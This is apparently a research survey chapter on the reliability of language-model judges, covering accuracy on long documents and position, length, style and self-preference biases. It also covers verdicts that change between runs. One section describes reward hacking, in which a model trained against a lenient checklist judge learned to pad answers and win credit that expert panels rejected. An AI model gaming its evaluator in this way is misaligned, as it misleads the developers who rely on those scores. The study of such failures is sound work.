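
Ties can bring a judge's accuracy below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. A judge's tie counts as correct only if the experts also tied, which is rare when the gold score is an average of several people's marks. If a judge gives two reports 8 out of 10 each and the experts' averages are 7.4 and 6.9, the judge gets no credit for that pair. A judge that gave every report an 8 would have an accuracy close to zero.

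A case also counts as wrong if the judge fails to give a valid answer. Some judges refused to score reports that touched on criminal law, and some prompts were too long for the model. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, not counting any rubric or reference.

The published accuracies don't separate ties and failures from real disagreements with the experts, but the rank correlations give some indication of how common each was. On research reports with their original layout, GPT-4o-mini with no aid had an accuracy of 0.35 and a Spearman's correlation with the experts of 0.37. The positive correlation suggests that it ordered more pairs correctly than incorrectly. If so, it reversed fewer than 35% of the pairs, and at least 30% were ties or failures.

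With references, GPT-5.2 tended to prefer the survey articles that the experts ranked lower, which ties can't explain. Its accuracy was 0.31 for structure and 0.23 for content, and its correlations with the experts were −0.27 and −0.33.

### Rubrics and references on long documents

The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight judges. The last row excludes creative writing because it had no suitable references.

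| Documents | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Research reports, original layout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Survey articles, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Survey articles, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Long reasoning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
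| Medical reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average without creative writing | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

References helped most on long reasoning, where accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.817. The gold label here depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one, so a judge without the reference had to solve the problem itself. These problems were also unusually hard to judge, because the original dataset was built from cases on which strong models disagreed. The gain is relevant to checklists, since a judge grading a sales report in *LongWeave* also compares an answer with a known one.

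Without long reasoning, references would have little overall effect. They improved accuracy on plain-text research reports and on the structure of surveys, but made no difference on reports with their original layout and lowered accuracy on the content of surveys. A judge can't use a reference to determine which of two medical reviews has more insight.

A rubric helped most with plain-text research reports, probably because it listed the qualities the experts had scored. The resulting accuracy of 71% may be near the practical limit, since the experts agreed with one another only 68% of the time.

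The two aids together did no better than references alone. The sharpest loss was on the structure of surveys, where each aid alone raised accuracy above 0.6 but the combination lowered it to 0.49. Prompts that exceeded the models' limits could explain some of this. The extra material may also have distracted the judges, but the study didn't test that.

### Longer documents are not always harder

Chen and colleagues also split each dataset into quarters by length and measured the unaided accuracy of four of the better judges in each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length for survey articles, long reasoning and research reports in their original layout. For plain-text research reports, it was highest in the second quarter. For creative writing, it didn't fall, and some judges did better on the longer texts. For medical reviews, the four judges showed no common pattern, though each quarter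 contained only about 45 cases.

Length itself may not cause the drops in performance. Each survey topic has one article by human authors and three by programs. The simplest program's articles average about 2,200 tokens, while the other three groups average between 23,000 and 47,000. The shortest pairs must therefore nearly always include an article by the simplest program, and may just be easier to rank. Difficulty may also explain the drops on long reasoning, because models tend to write more when a question is difficult.

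The texts that Peng and colleagues compared also differ in more than length. Judges checked items on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and on records of AI coding work, which average 49,400 tokens. These records contain the commands the model ran, its failed attempts and its repairs. The table shows balanced accuracy for three of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
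|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The smallest of the three judges declined far more than the others, so researchers who want to save money with a small judge should test it on documents as long as those it will grade. Human annotators also did worse on the coding records (90.5%) than on the reports (94.5%), so some of the decline comes from harder material.

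None of these studies placed the same passage and the same item in documents of different lengths, so none of them isolated the effect of length.

### Long answers that miss the question

Two errors by Qwen3-Max, the judge in the most accurate set-up, show how a long answer can mislead a judge. In the first, a user wanted to use the chemistry program Gaussian to simulate an external electric field acting on a catalyst, but the molecule's orientation was uncertain, so it was unclear which direction the field should have. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered Gaussian's commands, another simulation program and other general topics, but only a few sentences dealt with the field's direction. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human experts gave it 5.87.

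In the second case, the user asked about the implementation of Streamable HTTP, which the AI company Anthropic had recently released as a way for programs to exchange data. The answer was about 14,000 tokens long and mainly described a different Anthropic feature that also involves streaming. The judge treated the two as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while the experts scored it 5.37.

A checklist might have prevented the first error. An item such as "Does the answer explain how to set the field's direction when the molecule's orientation is unknown?" would have directed the judge to those few sentences. A checklist would help less with the second error, because a judge that confuses two technologies could make the same mistake on every item about them. That judge would need a reference that explains the difference.

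These cases show that a judge's scores can be much too high, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that the judge ranked the reports wrongly, because it might have given better reports even higher scores.

### Grading a legal exam

A language model judge can overrate a document even when given the grading criteria and the correct analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read a case and write a judgment. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments, the longest of which was more than 3,500 words. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade the same texts.

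| Author of the judgment | Committee's total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for use of the law, out of 30 | GPT-4o's score for use of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three, but GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. The committee's totals differ by up to 29 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, while the committee ranked GPT-4.1 higher.

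GPT-4o's scores exceeded the committee's most on use of the law and analysis of the facts, which together account for 50 of the 51 points between the two totals for GPT-4.1's judgment. On language, GPT-4o was within a point of the committee for two of the three texts, and it gave the construction of GPT-4.1's judgment 15 points, while the committee gave it 18. The committee found that some provisions in the texts didn't exist and that some real ones didn't apply, though it remarked that the texts looked convincing at first glance.

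GPT-4o had to give one score of up to 30 for whether a judgment used existing, necessary and applicable law. To do that well, it had to find every citation, compare each with the correct analysis and decide how many points to deduct for each mistake. A checklist would have divided this into questions about particular provisions. Karp and colleagues didn't try one, so their result is evidence only about broad criteria. It also comes from only three texts, all about one case, and a judge model released in 2024.

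A larger legal study, *AppellateGen* (2026), reported much better agreement. Four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 appeal cases, and the Spearman correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for verdict consistency.

These correlations don't rule out the kind of inflation seen in the Polish exam, because a rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, not how high they are. GPT-4o swapped the top two judgments in the exam and placed the third correctly, which gives a correlation of 0.5, within the range in *AppellateGen*. A correlation that high can be useful for ranking systems, but it isn't evidence that a document deserves to pass.

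### Experts who disagree with one another

The Polish committee provided a single official grade, but experts often disagree about long reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured this disagreement for a benchmark of computer science questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores:

- the share of required points that the report covers
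- the share of paragraphs that are relevant to the question
- the share of citations that support their claims
- the share of claims that their citations fully support

Five experts compared reports by six systems on 200 questions. For each question, two of the experts ranked three reports, with ties allowed, which gives 600 pairs in total. The two experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs, and the average of the language model judge's four scores agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Because ties were allowed, chance agreement is about a third.

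The judge therefore agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But on the pairs where both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, so disagreement between the experts doesn't explain all of its errors.

Changing the judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with six judge set-ups, including Gemini 2.5 Flash again, and the judges' agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%.

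The choice of systems to compare mattered much more. For the two best systems, the experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 43.4%. For the best and worst systems, agreement rose to 73.1% among the experts and 83.7% between the judge and the experts. In earlier benchmarks of research reports, agreement between judges and experts ranged from 50% to 75%, and some of that spread probably comes from differences in how similar the compared systems were.

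The judge agreed somewhat more with the experts when its scores were averaged over many reports to rank the six systems (Kendall's tau-b of 0.40) than on individual reports (0.25). Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the research tool Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting Elicit's reports to a common format made them less appealing to the experts. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems was 0.70, but this is probably too optimistic, because leaving out the system on which the judge and experts differ most is bound to raise the correlation.

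Another test had experts assess each quality directly. On 60 pairs of reports, the judge's score for required points agreed with the experts' overall preferences only 25.0% of the time. When the experts rated how well each report covered what they expected, agreement rose to 58.3%. An expert may prefer a report that covers fewer points because it is better organised or has better citations, so overall preferences are a poor test of a judge that checks constraints.

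The judge also agreed less with experts who had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew very well. It matched their overall preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs, compared with 65.0% of 60 pairs for experts on questions close to their field. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance, and one of the six systems changed between the two tests.

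### Verdicts on single items

In another test by Hwang and colleagues, fifteen researchers read 80 claims that the judge had also checked, along with the passages the claims cited. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation did. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Judges on *IF-RewardBench* were similarly lenient and tended to miss violations.

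Three other studies of long reports compare judges' verdicts on single items with human labels. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses items much like the triples in a *LongWeave* biography. A program collects linked subjects from Wikipedia, and a model turns each link into an item about whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. The benchmark has 44,102 items for 144 research questions, or about 306 for each report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rates each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and only satisfied items earn credit.

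*FinResearchBench II* (2026) uses a panel of three models to judge financial reports, with three financial analysts as the human experts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tests GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of reports by three commercial research tools. The table compares these results with those of Peng and colleagues.

| Study | Human labels | How well judges matched them |
|---|---|---|
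| Peng and colleagues | 1,615 items | Balanced accuracy of 94.7% for the best judge |
| Huang and colleagues | Items on research reports | Macro-F1 of 0.893 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 items | Agreement of 84.8%, compared with 81.1% between experts |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Items on reports by three tools | Macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |

The rows use different measures, so they don't form a ranking, but they suggest that judges are considerably more reliable on specific items than on the overall quality of a long document. People also agree more on specific items. The experts in *FinResearchBench II* gave the same verdict 81% of the time, while those who compared whole reports for Hwang and colleagues agreed on 55% of pairs. The gap exists partly because the second group could also declare a tie.

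*ResearchRubrics* has the lowest scores in the table, although Peng and colleagues took some of their items from it. They removed about 6% of their source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which is too few to explain why their scores are higher. Their newer judges probably explain more of the difference, and their cleaner labels may too. Two groups independently labelled every item in their study and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then rechecked the rest against the evidence.

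The number of possible verdicts also affects judges' performance. When *ResearchRubrics* allowed a "partial" label, macro-F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Judges had similar trouble with partial compliance on shorter texts.

*FinResearchBench II* uses its comparison to justify keeping only items on which all three judges agree. The judges disagreed on 616 of the 4,052 items, and the experts also disagreed on 60% of those. Dropping the 616 items removes many unclear ones, but also some on which the experts all agreed and at least one judge was wrong.

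The highest figure comes from *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), in which five annotators reviewed a judge's scores on 254 criteria for ten research reports and approved 97.5% of them. But this test was too easy to pass, because the annotators saw each score and the judge's reasoning and only had to say whether these were reasonable. They could approve a score even if they would have given a different one.

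Hwang and colleagues found direct evidence that a judge's reasoning influences the people who read it. They returned to 151 cases where an expert and the judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the expert the judge's verdict, with its reasoning where available. The experts kept their original answer only about 15% to 17% of the time, and otherwise adopted the judge's verdict or decided that the question was subjective. Some of these changes may have corrected real mistakes, but human labels are a fair test of a judge only if people record them before seeing its verdicts.

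## Systematic biases in judge verdicts

A biased judge makes errors in one direction because of something irrelevant to the constraint. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described how judges could favour a text because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because they had written it. Later researchers added a preference for polished style. Position can only matter when a judge compares two texts, but length, authorship and style can also affect a yes-or-no verdict on a single text.

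### The order of two texts

Researchers isolate the effect of order by having a judge compare the same two texts twice, with their places swapped the second time. An unbiased judge should pick the same text both times. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the creative writing and medical reviews in LongJudgeBench, without giving the judges rubrics or references. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different text.

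| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that some judges rely on position instead of stable standards of quality. However, a judge that can't tell two texts apart will also sometimes contradict itself when their order is swapped. If it picks a given text with probability p in each order, and the two choices are independent, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that a higher rate means order itself affects the choice. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly exceed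 50% on creative writing. GPT-5.2's 55.6% on medical reviews comes from only 90 pairs, so it could be chance. The lower rates may combine position bias with real uncertainty.

The direction of position bias depends on the judge. The four open models that Awuni and colleagues tested chose the first text 78% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used short summaries of news articles, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on those summaries, despite its 62.0% on creative writing, so a test on short texts may not show how a judge treats long ones.

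Contradictions are also common on other short texts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, found an average error rate of 31.4% among eight judges after a swap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three smaller judges contradicted themselves on 25% to 76% of pairs.

By contrast, Soumik (2026) concludes in *Judging the Judges* that position bias is now negligible. Five judges compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and none chose one position more than 4 percentage points more often than the other. But a judge can easily see that two identical texts are equal and declare a tie. The test is therefore weak evidence about texts that differ but are close in quality, where position could more easily decide the result.

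### Position in a text or checklist

Judging one text at a time removes any bias from the order of the candidates, but the position of evidence within the text may still affect the verdict. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models checking financial documents found errors near the end most easily, then those near the beginning, and did worst in the middle. The paper attributes this to models returning to the opening as they build an understanding of the document, and to the ending still being recent when they answer. But it compared different errors in different places instead of moving the same error around, so the errors in the middle may also have been inherently harder to spot.

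*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) varied the position of a changed sentence and found that this affected judges' scores for how similar two documents were. The effect appeared even in documents of five sentences or fewer. Because the study measured similarity scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, it is unclear how large the effect would be on a checklist.

An item's position in the list also affects its score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with all the criteria for a text in one request. They rotated the order of the criteria and changed nothing else. They then compared each criterion's average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, in the positions where it scored highest and lowest. The gap averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the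 largest was 0.80. Of 60 statistical tests, 58 showed an effect of order.

In *LongWeave*, the verdict on a fact may depend partly on the fact's place in the batch that the judge receives. A separate request for each item would remove this effect, but yes-or-no items may be less sensitive to order than scores for coherence or empathy.

Even when a judge assesses a single item, the order in which the prompt lists the possible answers can affect the verdict. Xu and colleagues also rotated the options in a scoring rubric. With five options, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time over all the rotations. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first. The bias remained with two options, where Gemma-3-27B's result is equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. A judge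 with this bias could give more positive verdicts because the prompt lists "yes" in the position it favours.

### Length

A longer answer often meets more requirements, so a judge may treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra words add nothing. By 2024, researchers had developed a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that adjusts its results for length to counter this bias.

Soumik isolated length bias by expanding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding useful content. An unbiased judge should call each original and its expanded version a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. A second test used the same formula on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a syntax for headings, lists and bold type.

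| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges preferred answers padded with filler. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, but with only 50 pairs, this could be chance. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They can evidently recognise useful content, even though some also favour filler.

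Length had no clear effect when judges marked exam answers against a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 questions from Taiwanese exams and graded both models' answers. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's on average but received almost the same marks (0.875 and 0.868 out of 1). On any one question, longer answers did tend to score higher, with a median correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, but Lin concludes that this is because they cover more of the criteria.

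That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out a length bias. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference. No human examiner marked the answers, and even the longer ones averaged only about 520 characters.

A checklist's items can also introduce bias. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that model-generated rubrics picked the better answer less often when the worse one was longer or used Markdown. Such rubrics can include stylistic requirements that the user never set, so a judge could apply an item like "Does the answer use clear headings?" correctly and still reward the worse text.

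### A test that holds the constraints fixed

Researchers can test a checklist judge for length bias by adding text that changes no correct verdict. The short biography of the ambassador Cathy Allen, which states five of its seven required facts correctly, is a convenient example. The test has four steps:

1. Add three paragraphs about the history of printing, without changing a word of the original biography.
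2. Have a person check that the new paragraphs don't supply, contradict or blur any of the seven facts. For example, a remark about middle-class readers could blur the verdict on Barry Ballard's middle-class background, which the biography leaves out.
3. Give the judge both versions, with the same items in the same order.
4. Repeat this for many biographies, and count the changed verdicts separately for facts that are present and facts that are missing or wrong.

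Suppose 100 biographies each have five correct facts and two that are missing or wrong. These invented results show why the last step matters:

| What the judge accepts | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that are present | 480 of 500 | 460 of 500 |
| Facts that are missing or wrong | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| All facts (the reported coverage rate) | 520 of 700 (74%) | 520 of 700 (74%) |

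The coverage rate doesn't change, but the judge has become less accurate. It misses 20 more of the facts that are in the text, probably because they are harder to find, and it marks 20 more absent facts as present. The term "length bias" usually refers only to the second change, which is leniency.

The judge should also grade the original version twice, because some verdicts will change at random. The researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of position by putting the padding before the biography in one version and after it in another.

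Padding can break some constraints, such as a word limit or a rule that the biography use only the supplied facts. The researchers then have to leave the corresponding items out of the comparison. Lee and colleagues therefore avoided adding text when they made altered responses for *MCJudgeBench*. They allowed only local rewording and reordering, and people then checked that every gold label still applied. Of 282 altered responses, 201 passed. Most of the others failed because the instructions were so restrictive that little in the response could be changed.

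### Polished and confident style

Soumik applied the same method to style by comparing Markdown with plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, and style affected every judge more than position did.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check this, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. The sample is small, but the largest gap, 40 points, is hard to explain by readability alone.

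The evidence that confident wording biases judges is weaker. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge may give a high score to a confidently phrased mistake, or to an answer that cites irrelevant or invented authorities. GPT-4o's high marks for flawed judgments in the Polish legal exam fit this warning, but nobody graded less confident versions of the same judgments, so the exam doesn't show how much their tone contributed to the marks.

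A direct test would compare "Ten of the 20 representatives met their targets" with "It appears that ten of the 20 representatives met their targets". Both give the correct number, so a judge should accept both. Replacing "ten" with "six" in both sentences would show whether a judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer when it is stated confidently.

Style probably influences verdicts on specific items less than it influences general scores. A judge rating a report's overall quality can count neat headings in its favour, but headings don't help it decide whether Ballard was born in 1979. Soumik's tests all compare two answers, so they don't show how much of the bias would remain when a judge checks a specific item.

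### Preference for a judge's own output

A judge may give its own responses the highest scores because it is biased toward them or because they are the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that many earlier measurements didn't separate these two explanations. It compares a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgments of the same responses, so that better writing doesn't count as bias.

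Awuni and colleagues show that a judge's apparent bias towards its own model family can largely reflect answer quality. They had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, but some came from another model in its family. A simple measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16 points and Yi showed no bias, but the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers.

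A fairer comparison holds the writer fixed and changes the judge. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's answers had a win rate of 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers had a win rate of 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both families therefore scored 7.6 points higher with their own judge. Across all four families, this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it didn't shrink when the researchers allowed for human judgments of quality.

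One proposed explanation for the family effect is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word piece in a same-family answer as to one in another family's answer. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, but Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect.

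Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found stronger links with a judge's ability to recognise its own output and with length than with predictability. Their study also covers yes-or-no items. For constraints that a text fails, they calculate:

self-preference ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own texts ÷ share wrongly passed in unrelated models' texts

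If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failing texts and 20% of other models' failing texts, the ratio is 1.5. The calculation covers only failing texts, so a judge doesn't get a high ratio just for writing better texts.

On IFEval, where programs supply the correct verdicts, the self-preference ratios for 12 judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47. Eleven were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The effect was much smaller than when the judges compared two texts, so judging items separately seems to reduce self-preference without removing it.

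The ratios were far higher for some judges on LiveCodeBench, where the judge decided whether code would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It was right on 97% of items overall, so the ratio compares fairly rare errors. The high ratio may come from a model making the same mistake about what a problem requires when it writes the code and when it judges it, which would inflate its score even without favouritism.

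Self-preference was more mixed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own responses by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, but Gemma 3 12B underrated its own by 2.1. Judges favored their own responses more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

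Other studies also disagree about how common the bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reverse in Llama 3 8B. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families' responses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect for three model families after removing differences in quality. In Lin's exam study, Luna and Sonnet differed by at most 0.012 out of 1 in the average marks they gave their own answers and each other's.

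These results don't support a fixed correction for every judge. Real differences in quality explain much of the apparent bias in simple comparisons, but some judges still favour texts from their own model family after researchers control for those differences. This bias seems weakest when the judge can compare the text with a clear correct answer, as it could for many of the questions in Lin's study.

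The substitute judges in *LongWeave* graded only texts by Llama 3.1 8B, so their scores can't show whether the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, favoured its own top-scoring news articles. To find out, Xiao and colleagues would need judges from other model families to grade the articles by Qwen and its closest competitors.

### Training a model against a judge

Biases can do more damage when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of response, the model can learn to produce that kind instead of meeting the constraint, which researchers call reward hacking.

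In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using one judge to score its responses against checklists. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses, but its verdicts were not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the checklist items that the training judge had newly begun to accept and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

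| Training judge | Subject | Newly accepted items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

These percentages cover only newly accepted items. The share could rise partly because the model had already learned the easier items, leaving fewer real improvements to find. But other results also point to reward hacking. The scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge instead, the model kept improving until training ended.

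The two judges made similar mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a statement without making it, or expressed a related but different idea.

A better judge didn't prevent the model from exploiting gaps in the checklist. The panel compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

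Mahmoud and colleagues link this to how the checklists were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on items that required something to be present, and less than 9% on items that checked that a claim was true or that something was absent. A model could therefore gain more by adding relevant-looking material than by removing errors. The researchers didn't retrain the model with a different balance of items, so they can't say how much of the decline the weighting caused.

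## Inconsistent verdicts on the same text

A judge is inconsistent if its verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed. Unlike bias, inconsistency doesn't have to push verdicts in one direction. Suppose a sales report states that "half the sales staff hit quota", and the judge has to check whether the report gives the number of representatives who met their targets. The judge might accept that sentence on one run and reject it on the next. Its verdict might also change after someone reorders the checklist or rewords the report without altering its facts. A different judge might also reach a different verdict on the same report.

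### Repeated runs

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how it chooses one. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in line with the probabilities. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1 will answer "no" about once in ten runs at temperature 1.

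For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at temperature 1 on the same 653 constraints. Their main measure is the share of constraints on which the five verdicts were not all the same. They also calculated how often pairs of runs disagreed. If a judge answers "yes" four times and "no" once, the constraint counts in full towards the first measure, but only 4 of the 10 pairs disagree.

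The last two columns of the table come from separate tests at temperature 0, in which the researchers changed the prompt or the response in ways that should not affect any verdict.

| Judge | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Changed prompt | Changed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
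| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 14.8% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
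| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

At these rates, if each model applied a 20-item checklist five times, Llama 3.2 3B would change its verdict on about seven items and Claude Haiku 4.5 on fewer than one.

Extended reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges that ran both with and without it, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became more consistent on every measure. Haiku changed its verdict on nearly five times as many constraints with reasoning as without. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a judge settles borderline cases. This is plausible, because the reasoning can differ between runs and lead to different conclusions.

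Setting the temperature to 0 reduces these changes but doesn't always eliminate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on pairs of chatbot answers from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

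The remaining changes probably come from the computers that run the models. A server processes several users' requests together, and how it groups them can affect the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause but didn't test it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how different hardware and request groupings affect token probabilities. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore be able to change a verdict only when the possible verdicts are almost equally likely.

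### Changed prompts and responses

Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict changed when they altered its prompt or the response. To alter the prompt, they reordered the constraints, presented them as labelled fields instead of a numbered list, or put the list before the instruction and the response. They also tested the 201 altered responses whose labels people had confirmed. In one of these, "Sunlight glows on a still pond" became "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond".

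The first column of the table exaggerates the effect of repeated runs relative to the prompt and response tests, because each verdict has five chances to differ. The second column compares only two verdicts at a time, as those tests do. By that measure, for all four commercial judges without reasoning, changing the prompt altered more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. A researcher who only repeats the same prompt could therefore underestimate how easily the verdicts change. For the two small open models, rerunning the same prompt altered more verdicts than changing it.

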